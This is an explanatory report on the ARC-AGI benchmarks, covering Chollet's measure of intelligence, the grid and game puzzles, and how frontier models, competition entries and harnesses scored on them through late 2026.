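# The pace of AI progress and how close AI systems are to human-level abstract reasoning

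## What abstract reasoning is and how it is tested

Abstract reasoning is the ability to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) test for it because a system that answers a question correctly may have worked the answer out, or its training data may have included that answer or a similar one. Today's leading systems are trained on an enormous amount of human writing and can answer many hard questions using only what they learned from it, so judging how fast AI is progressing requires distinguishing between these two possibilities.

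In the 1940s Raymond Cattell drew a similar distinction in people, dividing intelligence into fluid and crystallised parts. Epifania, Brancaccio and colleagues (2026), in *Generation of rule-based matrices with the matRiks package*, summarise his definition of fluid intelligence as the ability to solve novel reasoning problems that depend little on schooling or culture. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and practised skill gained through experience. The idea was largely Donald Hebb's. Brown (2016), in *Hebb and Cattell*, found from the two men's letters that Cattell had adopted Hebb's "intelligence A" and "intelligence B" and renamed them.

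John Horn, who developed the theory with Cattell, illustrated the difference with a riddle. A hospital has 100 patients. Some of them, an even number, have one leg and wear one shoe, and half of the rest go barefoot. How many shoes are the patients wearing? Someone who has learned algebra can write *x* for the number of one-legged patients and find that it cancels out. A boy too young for algebra can notice that the two-legged patients average one shoe each, as the one-legged patients do, so the answer is 100.

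The best-known tests of fluid intelligence include Raven's Progressive Matrices, which show a grid of abstract drawings with one missing and ask for the drawing that completes it. People compare rows and columns, guess a rule (each shape turns by a quarter, say), check it across the grid and apply it to the gap. Epifania and colleagues add that psychologists need to keep such items out of circulation, since a problem is no longer novel to someone who has seen it. The same difficulty arises when testing machines.

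### Skill and the efficiency of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) applied the psychologists' distinction to computers. AI researchers had mostly measured progress by skill. They picked a task that people find demanding, such as chess, and treated a win as a step towards intelligence. Chollet objected that developers can raise a system's skill by writing expert players' knowledge into the software, or by training the system on so many games that it meets nearly every kind of position in advance. In both cases, the higher score may reflect the programmers' effort or the amount of training more than any ability to cope with something new. For example, a program with a stored reply to every possible chess position would play chess perfectly but could not play draughts at all.

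Chollet therefore proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its notation, the definition looks like this:

> intelligence = the average, over a range of tasks, of
> skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

A system is intelligent over some range of tasks, called the *scope*, rather than in general. Comparing it with people therefore makes sense only on tasks that people can tackle too.

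*Generalisation difficulty* measures how far the test cases are from the practice cases. Chollet defines it using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. The calculation starts with the shortest program that does best on the practice cases. The difficulty is the least code that must be added for that program to solve the test cases, divided by the length of the shortest program that solves them from scratch. The result is close to 0 if the practice solution already solves the test cases, and close to 1 if it doesn't help.

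*Priors* are the part of the solution the system had before it began to practise. *Experience* is the relevant new information it took in while practising, so repeated copies of an example add nothing. Both are in the denominator, so skill gained through more priors or experience raises the numerator and the denominator together. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after twenty hands and the other after twenty million. They are equally skilled, but the first scores far higher on Chollet's measure, provided nobody had built the rules of similar games into it.

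The full formula also weights each task by its value and averages over the different courses of practice a system might receive. Nobody can calculate it for a real system, since no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task. It is more useful as a specification for a test. The test should fix the priors, limit the system's experience and set problems that are new to both the system and its developers. A programmer who knows the problems in advance can code the answers by hand.

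### The grid puzzles

Chollet published a test of this kind, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, alongside the argument. It is now called ARC-AGI-1. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the ARC Prize Foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. The first two versions consist of static grids, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions.

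In the grid format described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), each task begins with two or more demonstration pairs, usually about three. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver then gets a test input, occasionally more than one, and must construct the matching output. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values. People see the values as colours, while a language model usually receives them as rows of digits. Unlike Raven's matrices, which offer a choice of answers, these tasks require the solver to fill in the entire grid, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The rules now allow two attempts at each test input, down from three in Chollet's original version.

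No puzzle is free of assumed knowledge. Chollet tried to limit it to what psychologists call *core knowledge*, a small set of concepts that people share from early childhood. The psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler set out the theory in 2007, and Chollet drew four groups of concepts from it:

- objects, which hold together, persist and affect each other by contact
- goals, as when one shape seems to chase or avoid another
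- small numbers, with counting, comparing and simple sums
- elementary geometry and topology, such as symmetry, rotation, inside and outside

Words, historical facts and school mathematics do not help on these tests. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that this rules out language as well as specialist knowledge. According to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), later work in cognitive science expanded core knowledge to six systems, so the list is less settled than it may look.

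It is debatable whether these assumptions make the test fair to both people and AI models. People have spent years watching solid objects move, whereas a model that reads the grids as digits has to recover the same notion of an object from text, although the public practice tasks are meant to expose solvers to every concept they need. Chollet conceded in 2019 that the puzzles might capture core knowledge imperfectly, and that nobody had yet established how well a score predicts ability on other tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) expands on the second point, arguing that if the definition of intelligence is tied too closely to one class of abstraction puzzle, the benchmark may end up measuring skill at those puzzles. This objection concerns whether the grids measure intelligence as Chollet defines it, not the definition itself, and only evidence from other kinds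 of task can answer it.

The score on a grid benchmark is the share of tasks solved, which belongs in the numerator of Chollet's fraction. It leaves out the denominator, which covers everything a system knew or had practised beforehand. In 2019 a designer could hope to keep the denominator small by making every task unique and giving few examples. These measures are less likely to work for a model whose training may have included millions of similar puzzles.

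### A puzzle worked by hand

The following puzzle is invented and much smaller than a real task. R, B and G stand for red, blue and green cells, and a dot stands for an empty cell.

```
Example 1                 Example 2                 Test
input       output        input       output        input       output

R R R . .   R R R . .     R R . . .   . . . . .     . G G . .
. . . . .   . . . . .     . . . B .   . . . B .     . G G . R     ?
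. . . . B   . . . . .     . . . B B   . . . B B     . . G . R
. . . . .   . . . . .     . . . B .   . . . B .     . . . . R
```

In Example 1, the red bar stays and the blue cell disappears. At least two rules fit this pair, "keep the red shape" and "keep the largest shape", so a solver who saw only Example 1 would have to guess between them. In Example 2, the red shape disappears and the larger blue one stays, which rules out "keep the red shape" but fits "keep the largest shape". Applied to the test input, the remaining rule keeps the five green cells and removes the red bar.

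Other rules also fit both examples. One is "erase every shape of fewer than three cells", which would leave both shapes in the test input in place. Most people would not consider this rule, or would quickly drop it, because nothing in the puzzle makes the number three special. A finite set of examples never determines a rule by logic alone, so the solver also needs a sense of which rules are simple or natural. The puzzles rely on people sharing this sense. The second attempt allows for some reasonable misreadings.

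The example also shows that a solver can reach the right answer with the wrong rule. If the test input had contained a large red shape and a small green one, "keep the red shape" would have produced the correct grid, and a scorer who looked only at the output could not have known that the rule was wrong.

### What a score depends on

ARC-AGI is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. A score means little unless the reader knows how the testers obtained it.

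One of these is who could have seen the tasks. Anyone can download the *public set*, and developers may train on it. Organisers do not publish the *semi-private set*, but testing commercial models on it means sending the tasks to the companies' servers, so there is some risk of a leak. The *private set* is not sent out. In the 2025 contest, entrants submitted their software, which ran without an internet connection on machines the organisers chose (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC-AGI-2*). ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks. Even a private set becomes less reliable with repeated use, because entrants learn a little from each score about what works on the hidden tasks. The organisers of the ARC-AGI-1 contests kept the same 100 hidden tasks from 2020 to 2024 and gave out roughly 10,000 scores on them.

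*Contamination* is the exposure of a model in training to a benchmark's tasks or close relatives of them. Keeping the tasks secret protects against memorised answers, but less well against training on near-copies. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles in the same style, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the successful reasoning. A hidden task might then be so similar to the training puzzles that the model would need to adapt very little. In Chollet's terms, the model's skill would come from experience supplied by the developer.

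A benchmark is *saturated* when the top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. ARC-AGI-1 was also too easy to separate the most able people. Chollet and colleagues report in *ARC-AGI-2* that people at the upper end of the ability range could solve over 97% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks without much effort, so even a perfect score could not have shown that a machine matched the best human reasoners.

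Most of the scores that attract attention come from *frontier models*, the most capable general AI models at a given date. These are language models, networks that learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A *reasoning model* is a language model further trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, so it can try a rule, find that it fails and try another. A model may also run inside a *harness*, software that feeds it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. A score achieved with a harness reflects the model and the harness together, and part of it may be due to the people who designed the harness for that particular test. The boundary between model and harness changes over time. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, step-by-step reasoning began as an outside addition to OpenAI's GPT-3 before OpenAI built it into o1, one of the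 earliest reasoning models.

Any claim that a system has reached human level also needs a *human baseline*, the measured human performance against which researchers compare its score. For ARC-AGI-1, the early evidence on the hidden tasks came from just two people, who scored 97% and 98%. Larger studies used the public tasks, and Chollet and colleagues caution that such results vary with who takes part, how motivated they are, how much time they have and what they see on the screen. The baseline also depends on whether it represents the average person, a strong performer or the pooled answers of a group.

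Rising scores on these tests leave three questions open. The first is how fast AI systems are improving, judging by scores reported with their date, test set and harness. The second is whether the improvement comes from refining known methods, with more computing power and practice material, or from new principles of learning. The third is how close the systems are to human-level abstract reasoning. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges that reasoning models outscore people on ARC tasks but finds it unclear whether they have the ability that Chollet designed the tasks to test.

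## Static grid puzzles: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

AI systems improved slowly on the grid puzzles for more than four years. Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in November 2019, and the best score on its private set was only 33% when the foundation announced its first ARC Prize competition on 11 June 2024. The record then rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Blog* lists a high of 39% ten days later and a score above 40% in July, and the best entry had reached 55.5% when the competition closed in November. That entry was not eligible for the prize, which went to a team called the ARChitects for a score of 53.5%. Chollet and colleagues link the jump to systems that adapt to each puzzle while working on it.

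The next advance came on 20 December 2024, when the foundation published results for a preview of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released. It scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and 87.5% with far more computing. The target for the foundation's Grand Prize was 85%, but o3 could not compete because entries had to run offline and cheaply. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, competition systems have a budget of $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents a task.

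The o3 runs cost from several hundred to tens of thousands of times as much per task, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the exact figures. Chollet and colleagues estimated $200 a task for the lower-scoring run and $20,000 for the higher-scoring one, which the foundation later revised to about $4,500. On either estimate, raising the score from about 75% to about 87% made each task more than 20 times as expensive. The foundation's leaderboard now excludes any system that costs more than $10,000 to run, a limit the higher-scoring run would have exceeded.

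### A harder set of puzzles

The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025, three months after the o3 result, and kept the same puzzle format. One reason for the new version was to replace hidden tasks that had been used many times. Another was that brute-force search could solve many ARC-AGI-1 tasks. In this kind of search, a program tries combinations of simple grid operations until one fits the examples, which takes computing power but very little insight.

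The new tasks make such a search much longer, because their rules have more parts. Chollet and colleagues describe tasks that apply several rules at once and others in which each step depends on the result of the one before. In some tasks the rule changes with the context, so a shape might move left if its border is red and right if it is blue. Some tasks also define their own symbols. A small key in one corner might show that a shape with two holes stands for green, and the solver first has to work out that it is a key. The invented puzzle in the previous section had a single rule, "keep the largest shape". An ARC-AGI-2 version might require the solver to find the largest shape, recolour it according to a key and then turn it if it touches the edge.

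Long rules are hard partly because a solver has to get every step right. One that gets each step right 90% of the time will get four in a row right only about 66% of the time, if the errors are independent. A system can therefore do well on ARC-AGI-1 and badly on ARC-AGI-2. *Results*, ARC Prize's list of model scores, contains several examples from October 2026. Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0% and 61.3%.

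### From single digits to 91%

When ARC-AGI-2 came out, AI systems scored in single digits. The 2025 competition drew 1,455 teams, and the winner, NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private set at $0.20 a task. The second-placed team scored 16.53%, and the fifth-placed team scored 6.53%.

Commercial models, which were not bound by the contest's limits, scored higher. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 a task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 led the unaided commercial models in ARC Prize's (2025) review of the year, with 37.6% at $2.20 a task. The start-up Poetiq then ran Gemini 3 Pro inside a harness that repeatedly checked and revised the model's solutions. This raised the score to 54% and the cost to about $31 a task, 38 times the cost of the model alone. Chollet and colleagues write that Poetiq reported similar accuracy using the same harness on Opus 4.5, at about $60 a task.

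The cost soon fell. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% without such a harness, at $1.90 a task. Human testers had received $5 a task plus an attendance fee, according to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. Early in 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77.1% at $0.96 a task and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 69.2% at $3.47, according to the newsletter article *Gemini Takes the Lead*. Google's score had more than doubled in a few months, while its cost per task rose by only 15 cents. The newsletter attributes the gain more to a better model than to longer reasoning, because the new model produced about as much text as the old one on a separate collection of tests.

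By 9 June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%, above the 85% target. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed with 92.5% in July and GPT-6 with 95.0% in September. The highest score on ARC Prize's list is 95.8%, from GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Weaker models were still far behind. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9% in October, about the field's level at launch.

None of those models could have entered the competition, which required systems to run offline. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, the goal for 2026 entrants was to score 85% on the private set within the contest's computing limits. The page also announced that this would be the last official contest on ARC-AGI-2 and that the grand prize would go to the top score. The results came out on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85% and that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields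 Model, came first with 91.25%. That is about 110 of the 120 private tasks, compared with 29 for the previous year's winner. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports the score as an offline result on hidden tasks, and calls the award the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

Entrants had modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks. It ran for up to twelve hours on four L4 graphics processors, which data centres use more for running models than for training them. A competition run covers the 240 tasks in both hidden sets, so the system had about three minutes per task.

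The table lists the main results, with a dash where a score has no cost figure. The private and semi-private sets contain different tasks, so a gap of a few points between Chen's entry and a commercial model does not show which is better.

| Date | System | Test set | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ARC-AGI-1** | | | | |
| June 2024 | Best system before ARC Prize 2024 | Private | 33% | – |
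| November 2024 | Best competition entry | Private | 55.5% | – |
| 20 December 2024 | o3 preview | Semi-private | 75.7% | about $200 |
| 20 December 2024 | o3 preview, more computing | Semi-private | 87.5% | $4,500 to $20,000 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 75% | $0.49 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Semi-private | 98.5% | – |
| 31 July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | Semi-private | 89.0% | $0.02 |
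| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Semi-private | 98.5% | – |
| **ARC-AGI-2** | | | | |
| March 2025 | Systems available at launch | Semi-private | under 10% | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | Private | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro in Poetiq's harness | Semi-private | 54% | about $31 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Semi-private | 52.9% | $1.90 |
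| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Semi-private | 77.1% | $0.96 |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Semi-private | 89.2% | – |
| 31 July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | Semi-private | 61.4% | $0.04 |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Semi-private | 95.8% | – |
| 4 December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, competition winner | Private | 91.25% | within the contest budget |

### How long each version lasted

AI systems took 61 months to reach the competition's 85% target on ARC-AGI-1, from November 2019 until the o3 result. On ARC-AGI-2 they took at most fourteen and a half months, from 24 March 2025 to 9 June 2026, which is less than a quarter as long.

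ARC-AGI-2 lasted about seventeen months by the stricter test of saturation. The best score rose from 95.0% with GPT-6 on 2 September 2026 to 95.8% with GPT-6.2 on 17 November, a gain of one task out of 120. ARC-AGI-1 was saturated by the same test by June 2026, after six and a half years. Ten entries on ARC Prize's list, from three companies, have the same ARC-AGI-1 score of 98.5%. They may all be failing the same one or two tasks, in which case the tasks could be flawed.

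The two periods differ too much for these figures to show a fourfold acceleration. For most of the first period, there were no reasoning models. The foundation published its first results for OpenAI's o1 on 13 September 2024, and o3 passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 only three months later. Reasoning models already existed when ARC-AGI-2 was released, and it lasted more than a year, longer than ARC-AGI-1 lasted against such models. However, developers already knew the format and could reuse any practice material they had made for ARC-AGI-1. The dates support the narrower conclusion that, once reasoning models existed, even a deliberately harder set of grid puzzles lasted less than a year and a half.

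### How far the cost fell

Costs fell even faster than scores rose. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 needed about $200 a task to reach 75% in December 2024. The forum post *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) compares this with Gemini 3 Pro, which did the same eleven months later for $0.49, a fall by a factor of about 400. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* page records a score of 89.0% at $0.02 a task in July 2026, slightly better than o3's best run. Depending on which estimate of the cost of that o3 run is right, the cost had fallen by a factor of 225,000 or a million in nineteen months.

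On ARC-AGI-2, the same DeepSeek model scored 61.4% at $0.04 a task. About eight months earlier, Poetiq's system scored lower at $31 a task, so the cost fell by a factor of at least 775.

These ratios overstate how much cheaper reasoning in general became. Both starting points were unusually expensive. Much of o3's cost came from making many parallel attempts at each task, and GPT-5.2 matched Poetiq's score within weeks at a sixteenth of the price, which suggests that Poetiq's harness was an expensive way to reach that score. The later figures are prices that companies charge, which can change even when the computing a task requires does not. A model trained on similar puzzles also needs less searching to solve a new one, and that saving would not carry over to unfamiliar problems. Even if these effects account for a factor of a hundred, the cost of a good ARC-AGI-1 score still fell more than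 a thousandfold in under two years.

Competition results are easier to compare because the organisers limit computing. In 2025, NVARC scored 24.03% at a cost of $0.20 a task. Chen's entry solved nearly four times as many tasks, at about twice the cost per task if it used the full budget described on the foundation's leaderboard.

### Engineering and science

These results can test a prediction ARC Prize made in December 2025, when the best competition entry stood at 24%. It judged that the accuracy gap on the two grid benchmarks was "primarily bottlenecked by engineering", meaning that known methods would reach 85% with enough work. It thought that closing the efficiency gap still depended on "science and ideas". Chollet and colleagues repeated the judgement in January 2026, with "fundamental science" in place of "science".

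The half about accuracy has held up well. Commercial models passed 85% within about six months and competition entries within a year. Frieder attributes the 87.22% entry to many complementary choices rather than any single component. The team took an open language model with 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), cut and compressed it to fit the contest hardware, and had several copies write and test programs for each puzzle. This was ordinary engineering, but it also relied on a model that somebody else had trained at great expense, and the contest's budget excludes the cost of that training.

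The half of the prediction about efficiency is harder to judge, because "efficiency" can mean two things. In the competition, it means solving the puzzles within a fixed amount of computing. By that measure, the prediction was too pessimistic. Four teams closed the gap in a year, and Frieder's account of one high-scoring entry describes no new scientific principle. A commercial model that solves 61% of ARC-AGI-2 for four cents a task supports the same conclusion.

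In Chollet's definition of intelligence, however, efficiency means how much skill a system gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience. A low price per task is weak evidence of that, since the model gained its experience before it saw the puzzle. Systems that start with almost no experience are more relevant, and they score much lower. In 2025 the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters and no general training on text, reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 but 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained another small network from scratch in an hour and a half. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7% on ARC-AGI-2, and the whole run cost 67 cents.

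A network of 76 million parameters, again trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard, Faisal reports. That is higher than NVARC's winning score from the year before, although the hidden tasks were different and a network trained from scratch may still have practised on many invented puzzles. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network. It searches for the shortest set of instructions that reproduces the examples, guided by hand-written detectors for core-knowledge concepts. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 each, and 31.53% on the competition leaderboard when combined with NVARC's system. Such programs learn from very few examples, but part of their efficiency comes from the concepts their designers wrote in, which would count as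 priors in Chollet's formula. The systems that pass 85% drew on far more than the few hundred public training puzzles, and none of the 2026 results shows a system reaching that level from those puzzles alone.

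## Interactive puzzles without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

The grid puzzles show the solver everything at once, and the task is always to fill in an output grid. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. Players can learn what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning only by playing.

### How a game works

Each game takes place on a 64 by 64 grid of cells, each in one of 16 colours. On every turn the player sees the current grid, or a short sequence of grids if something is moving, and then chooses an action. *ARC-AGI-3* lists seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Each game uses only some of them. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. A language model again receives the grid as text, along with a short prompt that at launch began "You are playing a game. Your goal is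 to win."

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games rely on the same core knowledge as the grid puzzles, with some intuitive physics such as gravity and bouncing. The designers left out letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also tried to make the games varied. They considered two games too similar if one program could play both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined.

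The foundation wants the games to test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* discusses several games, including cd82, which requires all four skills. The player controls a container of paint and has to recreate a pattern shown in the top left corner. Exploration means pressing keys and noticing that one turns the container and another dips it. Modelling means working out how these effects combine, since the direction the container faces determines where the paint goes. Goal-setting means realising that the pattern in the corner is something to copy. Planning means finding a series of turns and dips that produces the pattern, and revising it if the result looks wrong.

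The public set has 25 games, and the semi-private and private sets have 55 each. The public games are easier and lack many of the rules found in the hidden games. Anyone can study the public games in advance, so the foundation keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard. To demonstrate the problem, it released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying moves that people had made.

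### How the score works

A system's score depends on how many moves it needs as well as on how many levels it completes. The measure is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines it in three steps:

> level score = (human baseline moves ÷ system's moves)²
>
> game score = (1 × level 1 score + 2 × level 2 score + … + *n* × level *n* score) ÷ (1 + 2 + … + *n*)
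>
> total score = average of all the game scores

The human baseline for a level is the median number of moves taken by first-time players who completed it. If there is an even number of those players, the baseline is the higher of the two middle counts. The system scores 0 on any level it doesn't complete.

Two caps limit the scores. A system that needs fewer moves than the baseline earns extra credit, but only up to a ratio of 1.15. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper applies this limit before squaring, which allows a level score of about 1.32, while the documentation gives the maximum level score as 1.15. A game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so using fewer moves on one level can make up for using more on another, but not for leaving a level unfinished.

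Suppose people need 20 moves for each level of a six-level game and a system needs 40. Each level score is (20 ÷ 40)² = 0.25, so the system scores 25% if it finishes the game. If it gets stuck after level 4, it scores 0.25 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 21, or about 12%. If it matches people on the first three levels and needs twice as many moves on the last three, it scores (6 + 0.25 × 15) ÷ 21, or about 46%. Without the squaring, a system that needed twice as many moves as people on every level would score 50%, which the foundation considered too generous.

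The score counts only moves, so a model can write thousands of words of reasoning before each one without lowering its score. Official runs stop a system once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, so a system that solves a level right at that limit earns 4% for it.

A score of 100% is well above the average person's result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. One reason is that the baseline for a level comes only from people who completed it, while a tester who gives up scores nothing for the remaining levels. In the game vc33, six of the ten testers listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* completed all seven levels, and the other four completed six, three, two and none. ARC Prize's original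 scoring was even stricter, using the second-best player as the baseline and giving no extra credit for beating it.

### Scores below 1%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among frontier models on the semi-private games, at 0.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.2% and xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 0.1%. A system that completes only the tutorial of a six-level game, in the human number of moves, earns 1/21 of the points for that game, or 4.8%. Opus 4.6's score was therefore equivalent to completing the tutorial in about six of the 55 games and nothing else.

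A much simpler system had done better in a preview contest in the summer of 2025, winning with 12.58% on three hidden games. The entry, from Tufa Labs, was a small network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen, so it wasted fewer moves than random play. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes this as a search that relies on reaching a win by chance. The final design discourages such searches, because the score penalises extra moves heavily and the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve less than once in 10,000 tries.

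The next models did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18% in the spring. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of the two models on the public games, along with the models' written reasoning. Coding assistants compared each replay with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings. Three kinds of error kept appearing.

The most common failure was to notice what an action did without working out the rule behind it. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 found by its fourth move that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the pattern, and it scored 0%.

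The models also mistook the games for ones they knew from training, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as the ball game Breakout. It based its theory of the whole game on a slight visual resemblance, then wasted moves testing rules that did not apply.

In other cases, a model completed a level without understanding it, much as a model can answer a grid puzzle correctly using a wrong rule. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The mistake showed in the second level, which required the player to push shapes and match them to targets. The model kept clicking on the targets instead and scored 2.04% for the game.

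The two models failed in different ways. In ar25, a game with mirrored movement, Opus 4.7 identified the mirror by its fourth move and completed the first level, but later inferred rules that did not exist. GPT-5.5 also mentioned the mirror effect, but kept returning to other ideas such as Tetris, Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize concluded that Opus 4.7 tended to commit to a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble committing to any. The evidence on GPT-5.5 is less direct because the model did not return its reasoning in normal runs, so ARC Prize ran it again in a mode that prompted it to describe what it was doing.

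### What the models could remember

Scores rose quickly in the summer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% around the start of June, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on 9 July. Two weeks later Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's low score, because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI examined the replays and found that much of the trouble came from the harness, which restricted the model's memory. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and deductions behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed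 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the conversation could hold at most 42 grids, even at one character per cell. On a long level, a model could lose its record of the opening moves before finishing.

OpenAI then ran Sol on the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. *Compaction* replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It thought for less time before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game again, and it followed plans more consistently.

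This finding casts some doubt on the earlier diagnosis of GPT-5.5. A model that can't look back at its own reasoning is likely to keep reopening questions it has already settled. This explanation is plausible but unproven for GPT-5.5, because OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 instead. It works less well for Opus 4.7, which kept its wrong theories from move to move.

The harness may also have favoured Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had. If so, some of Opus 5's lead over Sol came from the test conditions.

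Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning, raised a separate doubt about Opus 5 because it showed a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 than ARC-AGI-3 had. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same genre, although Witness cannot show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that the results do not rule out a broader gain in reasoning, since a puzzle with familiar mechanics may not test novelty.

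### Harnesses built for the games

Other developers gave the models more help than OpenAI did in its two settings. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe Schema, a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against past moves and uses it to plan. They report 98.98% on the public games with Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. For these scores, they reran any game that scored below 80 with Fable 5, or with Sol at its highest reasoning setting, and kept the better result, whereas human testers had only one attempt at each game.

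NVIDIA adapted Agentic Variation Operators (AVO), a system it first used to speed up code for graphics processors, and ran it on the public games. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a news article about GPT-6 Astra, says NVIDIA's harness took Opus 5 from 30.2% to completing every level. That comparison overstates the gain, because the 30.2% comes from the harder semi-private games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar result for Opus 5 with a general toolkit for building AI agents. The toolkit's harness writes each move to a log file that the model can consult later.

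By the summer, existing models could play nearly all the public games efficiently with the right harness, the software built around a model. This doesn't show that they could do the same with unfamiliar games, because outside developers can study the public games while they build a harness and can't run the semi-private ones themselves.

ARC Prize had tested this point before the launch. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then ran the harnesses on the rest of the public set, which the researchers had not seen. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35. The TR87 result shows that the model could read the grids well enough to play. ARC Prize took the BP35 result as evidence that carefully engineered harnesses do not carry over to new games and are therefore a poor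 measure of general progress.

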